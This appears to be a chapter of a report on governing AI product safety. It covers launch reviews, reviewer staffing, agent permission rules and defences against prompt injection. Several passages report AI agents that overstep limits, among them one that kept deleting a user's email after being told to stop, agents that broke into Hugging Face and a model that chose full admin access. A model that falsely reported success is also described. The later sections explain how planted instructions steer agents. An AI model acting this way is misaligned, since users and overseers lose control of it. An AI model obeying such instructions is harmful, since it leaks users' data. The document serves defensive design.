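Microsoft has a comparable chain for chatbots that remember their users. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), general AI principles lead to a company-wide Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft rebuilt over the past year. Some of the standard's requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only to particular scenarios. For example, a new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation. It requires techniques to prevent "anthropomorphic behavior" and sets boundaries against emotional entanglement,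 with stronger safeguards for young people. Policy, engineering and research staff maintain guidance that translates such requirements for engineers. An open-source framework, ASSERT, helps turn written descriptions of behaviour into automated tests.

Somebody still has to interpret the guidance and decide, for example, whether "I'm glad you're back" counts as anthropomorphic behaviour. Until the guidance settles that, two testers will score the same reply differently, and so will two automated graders. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant flaws in common tests in which one AI system grades another. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company had people read or listen to test conversations with the voice version of its Copilot chatbot to check the AI's grades.

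Giving two reviewers the same cases is an inexpensive way to check their instructions, but the overall rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose each reviewer flags five conversations out of 100, and only one conversation is flagged by both. They agree on 92 of the 100 conversations but disagree on eight of the nine that either of them thought were harmful. The company should look at the flagged cases separately, and rewrite the instructions before blaming the reviewers.

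### Central teams, embedded staff and a mix

A central safety team can write one rule on threats and apply it to the chatbot, the voice mode and the shopping agent. Its head can report to someone who has no growth target. But a central team is slower, because it often hears about a feature late, knows less about how it works, and has a queue of reviews. Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day.

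Safety staff embedded in a product team hear about a feature early in its design, when changing it may take an afternoon. But different teams' rules tend to become inconsistent. Embedded staff also work for a manager whose success depends on launching, and safety work often hurts the metrics companies use to judge managers. Stamos tells his students that many executives see trust and safety as a "cost center" that slows development, blocks accounts and reduces engagement. He adds that Meta moved 700 staff to work on the growth of Reels, its short-video feature, while refusing to hire for child protection.

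Large companies can combine a central team with staff inside product groups. At Microsoft, a central Office of Responsible AI oversees high-risk uses, while "champions" in the product groups help with daily work. Division-level leaders support a council of corporate vice presidents from across the business. The company's president and chief technology officer lead the council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. Safety leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board. The champions' independence depends on who decides their pay and promotion. A champion will hesitate to delay a launch if the head of that product writes her annual review. A better arrangement is for specialists to sit with the product team while the central safety head hires, assesses and promotes them.

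OpenAI merged safety with research in 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees in a memo that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in model, product and launch decisions, The Next Web reported in July. That is the usual argument for embedding safety staff, and a good one. The drawback is the reporting line. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, published by aidatumpoint, describes safety teams reporting to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen. Safety staff may now enter the discussion sooner, but Chen is also responsible for delivering models, and his memo noted that release cycles had become much shorter. The merger would worry an outsider less if someone outside research could still stop a launch.

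### Who can stop a launch

Every launch needs one named person who can block it. For safety, this should normally be the head of the central team or a deputy. The general counsel may need the same power over legal duties. If a committee holds the power, each member can assume somebody else will object. A company that builds on another developer's model also needs a named contact at that developer who can correct or roll back the model.

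The person who can overrule a refusal should be senior to both the safety head and the product head, which in many companies leaves only the chief executive. If the product head can overrule a refusal, it is only advice. The company should also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers by the launch date. The safer default is to wait, since otherwise a product team could avoid review by scheduling the launch for a time when nobody is available to answer, such as a Friday evening.

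A short record of the decision should include the product version, the test results, any objections, the name of whoever decided and the conditions attached. An executive who has to sign a sentence such as "I am launching although the age check failed one test in twelve" will probably read the test results first. The record also preserves the conditions, because people easily forget a promise to limit a feature to adults "for now" once the staff who made it have changed jobs.

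Auditors need a record of written warnings, and a company without one will have trouble learning from its mistakes. Lawyers may object that the warnings will look terrible in court, and they will sometimes be right. Staff who expect a regulator to read every sentence may also soften their objections or make them only by phone. Sticking to facts and reasons in the warnings reduces the legal danger without hiding the disagreement.

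A large company would work too slowly if a person had to approve every change. Most changes are harmless, so the problem is to find the few that need a person's attention. Microsoft and Meta both use questionnaires to sort projects, but they have described rather different safeguards for that process.

### How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses

Microsoft's teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI of sensitive uses, as Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. A use is sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could do any of the following:

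- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

Because the definition includes "foreseeable" misuse, a team can't avoid review by saying that it built the product for something else. The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and they can consult a wider panel on difficult questions. They advise the product team and then set requirements, which often go beyond the company's general standard.

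Microsoft says the office has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, qualified because of its agentic capabilities. Those capabilities aren't one of the three criteria, so the office seems to apply the criteria broadly. That is probably right, because even a product that only sends email can cause serious problems.

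The review of Copilot Health shows what reviewers can add. The product lets users combine health questions with medical records and data from wearable devices. The reviewers and the product team worried about answers that were correct but lacked context. For example, a user who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to something more serious. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians and members of the public took part in evaluations. Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

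Microsoft chose which cases to describe, and both end with a release. The number of reviews doesn't measure how often the office refused a product or how often an executive overruled the office. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy some applications. A yearly count of products refused, changed and approved against advice would be better evidence of the office's power.

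### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta used to have people review new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before launch. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025), who had obtained internal documents, reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

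This also gave product teams more power over launches. Risk assessors previously had to approve a feature before it could go out, but under the new system the product team would usually decide whether to ask for a human review. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* adds, citing The Information, that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

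Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how fast they launch. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny and therefore more harm. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more sympathetic to automation. She thought it could cut duplicated work and was necessary for a company that wants both speed and quality, provided that people check the system.

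Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, later objected to NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. As he described it, people write rules in advance, for instance on when a product must delete data, and the system applies them and sends anything they don't cover to a person.

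Sherman makes the plan sound more reasonable, but he doesn't answer Krieger. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and named youth protection and AI governance among the first areas to use them. A change to a teenager's account can be low-risk, but somebody has to recognise when it isn't, and the system relies on answers from a team that wants to launch. If Meta made 10,000 changes a year, automated 9,000 of the reviews and wrongly treated 1% of those as low-risk, 90 risky changes would get through. An audit of a random 5% would find four or five of them, probably after launch.

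Microsoft also has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then selects the requirements for their project. It says it has added quality control to this process. Since both companies use automation, the more important questions are whether certain answers always trigger a human review, whether someone outside the product team checks the answers, and whether that person can stop the launch. "Does this feature let adults contact children they don't know?" is a good trigger because a false answer is easy to expose. If employees are instead asked "Is this feature risky for children?", they may answer no because they hope it isn't.

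Users in the European Union may notice less of the change, because Meta's internal announcement left decisions about EU products and data with its Irish headquarters. Meta also can't drop its privacy reviews in the United States, because a 2012 agreement with the FTC made them mandatory, according to current and former employees. Meta announced further automation in March 2026, saying that AI systems would replace outside companies that review content. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the automated risk reviews have worked. The most useful figure would be how often Meta's auditors overturned an automatic approval.

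### The Robinson resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the framework it uses to judge dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He then resigned and explained why in the Atlantic article "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published on 3 October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

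Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that he cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where careful planning and layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

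OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A spokesperson also said the company was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. This supports OpenAI's reply, since somebody evidently could stop a launch, but it doesn't show whether the tests were strict or early enough.

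Robinson's argument is strongest for failures that nobody can reverse. A company can't undo a break-in, whereas it can correct a clumsy answer about medication doses within hours of the first complaint, although the first user may already have been harmed. Some learning after release is unavoidable for very rare failures, because tests before launch will miss many of them. Designers of a nuclear plant don't have that excuse, but they also don't have to plan for unrestricted input from a billion customers.

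Robinson's resignation gives outsiders specific claims to investigate and shows that one well-placed employee cared enough about the problem to leave, but not how many of his colleagues agree. Contented employees rarely publish essays about their jobs, and unhappy ones who need the work keep quiet, so public accounts could overstate or understate discontent. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working. His complaint also concerned advanced models in general, so it is weak evidence about narrower questions, such as how quickly OpenAI handles reports of blackmail on ChatGPT.

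When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. Gizmodo lists several later exits, including that of Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* adds Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, who left in 2026 after less than a year. These examples don't establish that turnover is unusually high, since people change jobs often in this industry. A comparison with departures from OpenAI's other teams would help, and written launch decisions would help more, since they would show how often safety staff objected and what happened next. Whatever their reasons for leaving, people take knowledge with them. If only one person knows why the company chose a certain threshold for self-harm alerts, her successor may relax it without realising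 what it prevented.

### Contracted reviewers

The people who read flagged conversations often work for a contractor. A company that launches in ten languages needs reviewers for each one, some of them at night, and may need twice as many in the week after a launch. A contractor can supply reviewers faster than the company could hire them, usually at a lower cost, and also handles shifts and payroll. Stamos lists managing such contractors as a standard part of operations work.

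Public information about these workers' conditions on AI products is thin. The best-known account dates from January 2023, when Time magazine reported that Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had paid workers roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for an OpenAI safety system, and that some described lasting distress. Those workers labelled examples to train a filter, so their experience may differ from that of people who review live accounts today. Reviewing chatbot conversations may be easier in some ways than reviewing videos, but a reviewer might have to read an hour of one person's suicidal thoughts to decide whether to escalate. Companies can write counselling, rest breaks and a ban on per-case quotas into the contract. Because the contractor has an incentive to say it provides these protections, companies should also ask reviewers directly whether they get them.

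Contracting also separates the people who see new forms of abuse from those who can do something about them. Suppose a reviewer in Manila notices that blackmailers have started asking the chatbot for "a friendly reminder to someone who forgot our agreement", and tells her team leader. If the contract rewards only speed and accuracy, the team leader may not report it to the AI company, and the classifier will keep missing the phrase. When the contract ends, the next contractor starts with the written instructions, which don't mention it.

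To prevent this, the company should own the instructions and case notes, give reviewers a direct channel to the policy team, and have a few of its own employees work through the same cases as the reviewers every week. These employees can then train a new contractor or take over during an emergency. These measures reduce the savings from contracting, but without them the company would pay to rediscover the same tricks.

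Some companies now want to replace the contractors with AI. Even before its March 2026 announcement, Meta had said that language models were outperforming people in some policy areas and could free reviewers to concentrate on harder content. Stamos expects operations staff to spend less time managing contractors and more time managing AI systems, with people reviewing the unusual cases. He also cites warnings from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, that AI struggles with context and culture, removes legitimate satire and journalism, and misses disguised abuse. Experienced reviewers are most valuable in those cases, which they learn to recognise by working through thousands of ordinary ones. If AI handles all the ordinary cases, the company will need another way to train the reviewers it keeps.

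## Deciding what an agent may do without asking

Reviewers usually see a case after the harm has happened. With an agent, a company can prevent some of the harm by deciding in advance which actions the agent may take alone and which need the user's approval. Policy staff can work this out with the product team in three steps.

First, they list everything the agent can do, described by its result. "Click a button" is useless as an entry, because a click can open a menu or order a sofa. Second, they rate each action on whether the user can undo it, what it could cost and who else would see it. The ratings should reflect the worst plausible mistake, since the usual result of sending an email is fine. Third, they assign each action to one of four treatments:

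- Act freely: the agent goes ahead and records what it did.
- Ask first: the agent pauses for a confirmation.
- Hand over: the agent stops and the user carries out the step in person.
- Refuse: the agent won't do it, even if the user asks.

For a household agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Possible cost | Who else sees it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
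| Compare prices in three shops | Nothing to undo | A few minutes | Nobody | Act freely |
| Put a television in the basket | Yes | None before payment | Nobody | Act freely |
| Email a neighbour | No | An offended neighbour | The neighbour | Ask first |
| Submit a school application | Perhaps, until the deadline | A school place | The school | Ask first |
| Accept a gym's terms | Not easily | A year's fees | The gym | Hand over |
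| Make the final payment | Only if the shop agrees | The price | The shop and the bank | Hand over |
| Permanently delete a mailbox | No | Years of records | Nobody | Refuse |

An action with even one bad rating requires confirmation. Whether the agent asks for approval or hands the step over to the user depends on how sure the company needs to be that the user has understood. Handing over gives more assurance, because people can approve a prompt without thinking, while typing in a card number takes some thought. Refusing makes sense for actions that users rarely need from an agent and that could do great damage.

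Refusing can also cause harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle. A household agent could also cause harm if it cancelled a hotel booking and then refused to pay for the replacement. Before starting a task like this, the agent should check that it is allowed to finish it.

An action's rating can change with the details. Moving an event in a private calendar is trivial, but in a shared calendar it may notify thirty people. A rule that allows one $5 purchase shouldn't allow a hundred of them. Earlier steps matter too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Emailing a rota to volunteers is harmless unless the agent pasted their medical notes into it in an earlier step. *Securing Computer-Use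 Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit oversight rule for each of five kinds of action: money transfers, deletions, use of credentials, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. The agent should ask before doing anything the list doesn't cover.

### Google's rules for auto browse

Auto browse is a feature of Google's Chrome browser that uses the company's Gemini model to carry out tasks on websites for paying subscribers. Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, used it to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026). Most of the rules in Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* would apply to a form like that.

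The parent describes the task, and Gemini presents a plan. Gemini starts work only after the parent checks that it has understood the request and the family's details, then clicks "Start Task". (An earlier version of Google's instructions didn't include this step.) Gemini chooses which sites to use, and Chrome restricts it to sites and actions relevant to the task. If the school's site requires a password, Gemini needs separate permission before Google's password manager signs in, which it does without showing Gemini the password.

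Gemini may ask the user to take over when a task requires creating an account, accepting terms of service or finalising a payment. It is meant to ask for confirmation before submitting a form, sending messages, changing the user's data, scheduling events or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Google also tries to make Gemini recognise and decline prohibited tasks, including those that may break its policy on generative AI.

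Finally, Google limits users to 20 tasks a day on its AI Pro plan and 200 on AI Ultra. It gives no reason, but the limits are probably meant to control computing costs. They also restrict what a thief could do with a stolen account, although 200 tasks would still allow a lot of fraud.

Google words these rules cautiously. It says Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation and "may ask" the user to take over, and it lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini could make. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains part of the reason. Chrome checks each address against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, so confirmation there doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", because the model has to recognise the final button in an unfamiliar shop and sometimes fails.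 A company's own list should record which rules its software guarantees and which depend on a model, because the company can promise users only the first kind without qualification.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat the same actions

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, can operate a browser on a remote computer under rules set out in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension lets its Claude models use the customer's own browser. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an older "classic" side panel and a newer one called Cowork.

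| Action | Google auto browse | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a task | User approves a plan | Starts on request | User approves a plan in the classic panel, but not in Cowork |
| Open a new site | Relevant sites only; confirmation for sensitive ones | Asks by default | Depends on the user's settings |
| Sign in | Separate permission | User fills in a secure form hidden from the model | Asks before entering sensitive information |
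| Submit a form or send a message | Confirmation | Confirmation if hard to reverse or binding | Depends on the user's settings |
| Make the final payment | Hands over | Confirmation | Refuses |
| Create an account | Hands over | Confirmation if it creates a commitment | Refuses |
| Delete something permanently | Confirmation | Confirmation | Refuses |

Each of the three companies handles the final payment differently. Anthropic's approach is the strictest, although in practice a refusal leaves users to pay by themselves, much as Google's handover does. For ordinary actions, Claude's default is the loosest. In the Cowork panel, an automated check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe, and Claude asks the user only when needed. Users can instead choose to approve every action or to skip all approvals. It is unclear whether Claude ever asks for permission when approvals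 are skipped, because Anthropic writes that Claude then doesn't pause to ask, but also that granting authorisations needs explicit permission in every mode.

OpenAI separates access to a site from permission to act there. A user who lets ChatGPT open an airline's site still has to confirm the booking. This is a good rule to copy, since people who let an agent look at prices haven't agreed to buy anything.

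Google has added plan review, while Anthropic has dropped it from its newer panel. Anthropic's own figures suggest that Google made the better choice. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Plans may simply contain more to object to. But users also see a plan once, in ordinary language, before the agent has done any work, so it is easy to correct.

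### Limiting what a mistake can reach

Unlike confirmations, limits on an agent's access work even when the user isn't paying attention. Least privilege is the principle of giving a program only the access its current task needs. An agent that compares electricity tariffs has to read the user's bills, but it doesn't need permission to change their bank details.

Models don't reliably follow this principle by themselves. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. Parker describes a design for Chrome in which a separate program that never sees web content decides which sites the agent may only read and which it may also click and type on. An agent planning a dinner could read a recipe site but fill in forms only at the grocer's. Instructions hidden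 in the recipe (a prompt injection) then couldn't make it post the user's address on a third site. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

OpenAI applies a similar distinction to apps. It says administrators of business workspaces can let ChatGPT read a connected app freely but require it to ask before making changes. Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) reports a Google proposal for restricted sessions in which agents would need authorisation to navigate, click or run scripts. Granting that authorisation once per session would help, since a prompt for every click would soon tire users.

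Short-lived access ends when the task does, and neither OpenAI nor Google quite offers that for sign-ins. OpenAI's remote browser starts without any of the user's existing sign-ins, but a new sign-in carries over to later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Google's permission to sign in to a site lasts until the user removes it. This saves users from typing passwords as often, but an agent that needed the utility account on Monday can still open it on Friday during an unrelated task. A safer default would sign the agent out at the end of each task and let users opt out of this site by site.

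An activity log lets users and staff reconstruct what an agent did. Chrome shows each step as the agent works and marks in the browsing history which sites it visited. The company needs a fuller record that includes the action the model proposed, the rule that applied, the exact wording of any confirmation, the user's answer and the action the software carried out. That action may differ from the one the user approved, which researchers call "approval laundering".

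A stop control has to work without the model's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. Both instructions were text for the model to interpret, and no other software enforced them. Of the 695 incidents studied in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), 42 involved a failed attempt to stop the agent or take back control. In 25 of those, the agent continued or escalated its mistakes even though the user objected.

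A stop button should make the software around the agent reject new actions, cancel queued ones and sign the agent out. The user also has to be able to reach the button. OpenAI's remote browser, for example, keeps working after the user shuts the laptop, so the user needs a way to stop it from a phone. Once the agent has stopped, the screen should list what it finished and what it left half done, such as a hotel booking it cancelled but didn't replace.

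### Letting the model only propose

A company can extend this arrangement to every action, so that the model only proposes actions and ordinary software with fixed rules checks and executes them. A cleverly worded message can't create an exception to those rules.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built such a system for a business application. It works as follows:

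1. The application publishes a list of actions, limited to those the current user has permission to perform.
2. The model chooses one and fills in its fields, such as a customer's name and new address.
3. Software checks the permissions and the fields, and returns a specific error if something is wrong.
4. If two customers match the name, the system asks the user which one is meant. For sensitive actions it also asks for a confirmation.
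5. The application carries out the action with its usual code.

In 25 trials, the system completed 23 tasks and executed no unsafe actions. A version with its safety layers switched off completed only 17. The version with safety layers did better because precise error messages showed the model what to fix, whereas the other version retried after generic errors or falsely reported success.

In two trials without the safety layers, the model changed the wrong record. The application's checks didn't catch the error because the user had permission for the change and the data had the right format. Twenty-five trials by the system's builders can't establish reliable rates, but this kind of error would occur in other systems too. Fixed rules can check whether an action is allowed, but usually not whether it is the one the user meant, so the agent still has to ask the user some questions.

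Agents that use websites benefit less from this method. In a business application, each action has a name and fields. On a website, the model may propose only a click on "Continue", and the software can't always determine whether that opens another page or places an order. Parker describes Google's partial solution, a second model that vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. This critic receives a description of the proposed action but never the web page, so a malicious page can't address it directly. But it also has less context, and it can be wrong. When a shop or calendar offers a direct connection with named actions, an agent should generally use that instead of clicking through the site, as OpenAI recommends.

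### What inattention costs

Suppose an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of making an error at each step, and a typical task has 30 steps. Two of those steps are consequential, such as sending a message and confirming a booking, and the agent asks the user to approve each.

- At least one error somewhere in the task: 1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%
- An error at one of the two consequential steps: 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2%
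- The same error when users catch 80% of them: 0.2% × 0.2 = 0.04%
- The same error when users catch only 20%: 0.2% × 0.8 = 0.16%

If constant prompts reduce the share of consequential errors that users catch from 80% to 20%, four times as many get through. For a product that handles a million tasks a day, that means 1,600 missed errors a day instead of 400.

These figures leave out errors that begin earlier. If the agent picks the wrong date at step 8, it may book the wrong day at step 29 without making another mistake. If half of the errors in the other 28 steps carried through like this, and users still caught 80%, about 0.3% of tasks would end badly instead of 0.04%. The confirmation therefore needs to show the outcome, including the date, the price and the recipient. A prompt that only asks "Allow click on Confirm?" would give the user no chance to notice the wrong date.

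The low error rate is part of the problem. Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day sees 40 confirmations, and at a 0.1% error rate, only about one every 25 days would involve an error at that step. After three weeks of harmless prompts, most people will have stopped reading them.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has since measured it with 1,053 paid testers on programming tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

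The automated check caught most of the commands that the testers caught. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding these tired testers to the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic ran this study to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may make them easier for a classifier to catch than a subtly wrong restaurant booking. But the gap is large enough that these objections probably don't reverse the result for this kind of command. The objections matter more for consumer agents, where often only the user could recognize the error.

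Yan's experiment is closer to that situation. Her 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and a second relied on automated review. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

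Rules set in advance protected people least, blocking 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than individual approval and 14.5 points fewer than automated review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went through, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted. A settings page full of "ask" options therefore makes users feel in control without protecting them much. For the most dangerous actions, the company should set the default to "never" and require users to change it deliberately.

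Some approval prompts don't tell users what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people grow less careful with familiar prompts and suggests showing whether an action can be undone. A consumer agent's prompt could read, "Send Ana's application to Hill Street School? You can't change it after Friday."

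Supervision helps in some circumstances. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a browser agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web design in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Better displays can make checking faster. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve participants found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned interface.

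All this favours having an agent ask for confirmation only at a few consequential steps, describing the outcome each time, with an automated check for everything else. A company can also test whether its users pay attention, as Anthropic did, by showing volunteers a harmless but obviously wrong request and counting how many approve it. If most approve it, that step probably needs a handover.

### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

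Google tells users of auto browse that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. There is a reasonable case for this. The user chose the task, approved the plan and can press Stop, and only the user knows whether the family wanted two tickets or three. If the company paid for every mistake, some customers would order freely and then blame the agent for purchases they regretted. The company would probably respond by making the agent ask permission for everything, with the results described above.

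The objection is that people can't supervise what they have delegated. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and says its safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". But a parent who watches an agent fill in every page of a ten-page form has saved little time. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said of an agent that needed checking at every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Watching may not be enough anyway. In 60 of the 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to intervene, for example because the agent acted too quickly or never paused for approval. The Consumer Federation of America also complains, in *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, that agents get more data, trust and access "and even less responsibility".

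The objection is right about steps where the agent never asked, but it is weaker when the user approved a prompt that clearly showed the wrong date. Responsibility could fall on whoever had a realistic chance to prevent the mistake, which would usually be the company when the agent didn't ask and the user when the prompt was clear. The company should also be responsible for a vague prompt, because only the company could have written a better one. The FTC's unfairness test supports this approach, since a sentence on a help page doesn't make an unannounced purchase reasonably avoidable.

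## Protecting agents from instructions hidden in web pages and messages

In a prompt injection, a stranger deliberately causes the agent's mistake by planting instructions in something it reads, whereas the mistakes in the previous examples were mostly the agent's own. The stranger often doesn't need the user's password, because the agent is already signed in.

### Why the attack works

A language model receives everything as one long sequence of text. The company's standing instructions usually come first, then the user's request, then whatever the agent has fetched, such as a shop page with customer reviews. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the user's part more weight. But the model follows these markers only because of its training, and nothing in its construction stops the words in a review from influencing what it does next.

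Ordinary software avoids this problem by keeping commands and data apart. If someone types a database command into the surname field of a well-built form, the database stores it as text. An agent can't treat everything on a web page as data, because it often needs to follow instructions there. To fill in a school's application form, for example, it may need to follow instructions to attach proof of address and write the day before the month. The agent has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and attackers write theirs to look as if they do.

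The owner of a site may not be responsible for hostile text on it. Parker points out that the text can be in a user review or in material that another company supplies to the page. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you* warns that the text may be invisible to users and could lead an agent, for example, to post details from the user's emails on a public website or forward the emails to an outside service. An agent with more access could also make payments or delete files. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, describes how the security company LayerX bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers already on sale, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet.

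### Training, scanning and separation

The first defence is to train the model to continue the user's task when it meets hostile text. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of attacks from automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models. OpenAI has built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trains its models to resist the attacks it devises. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that GPT-Red learned through self-play. Training helps a lot, but a sufficiently unusual attack may still succeed.

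Anthropic uses detectors it calls probes to scan each page or email that Claude opens. If a probe finds a likely attack, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting.

Because hostile pages are rare and scanners make mistakes, a warning can make more sense than ending the task. Suppose an agent opens 10 million pages a day, one in 10,000 is hostile, and the scanner catches 90% of hostile pages but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 900 hostile pages and about 100,000 harmless ones. If every flag ended the task, more than 99% of interrupted users would have been in no danger.

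A third approach separates trusted from untrusted text. The simplest form, spotlighting, marks all outside text and tells the model to prefer the user's instructions, but the model still reads all of it. The stricter "dual-LLM" pattern uses one model to plan and act without ever seeing untrusted text. A second model reads the page but cannot act, and returns only what the plan asked for, such as a price. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, adds software that tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go. Microsoft's FIDES works similarly, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it with spotlighting among Microsoft's defences.

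Strict separation suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as collecting three electricity tariffs and emailing them to the user. It suits browsing less well, because the second page of a form may depend on the answers to the first, and the planner has to know what that page contains. Even a perfectly separated system can let a false price through, because the plan asks for a price.

The remaining defences limit which sites the agent can read or change, and check each proposed action against the user's request. Chrome uses both.

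### How Google designed Chrome's defences

Suppose a user asks Gemini in Chrome to find a child's raincoat for under $40, and one shop's page has a review containing hidden instructions for the agent. The planning model, which chooses each action, reads that review along with the rest of the page. Google trains the model on known attacks and uses spotlighting, but Parker still calls it "inherently vulnerable". The design he described in December 2025 therefore relies on other components that don't read the page.

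One is the gating function, the program that decides which sites Gemini may read and which it may also act on. If the review makes the planner request access to the user's webmail, the gating function checks whether webmail is relevant to raincoats. It isn't given the review, so it should refuse. A similar check applies when a page starts a redirect to a new site by itself.

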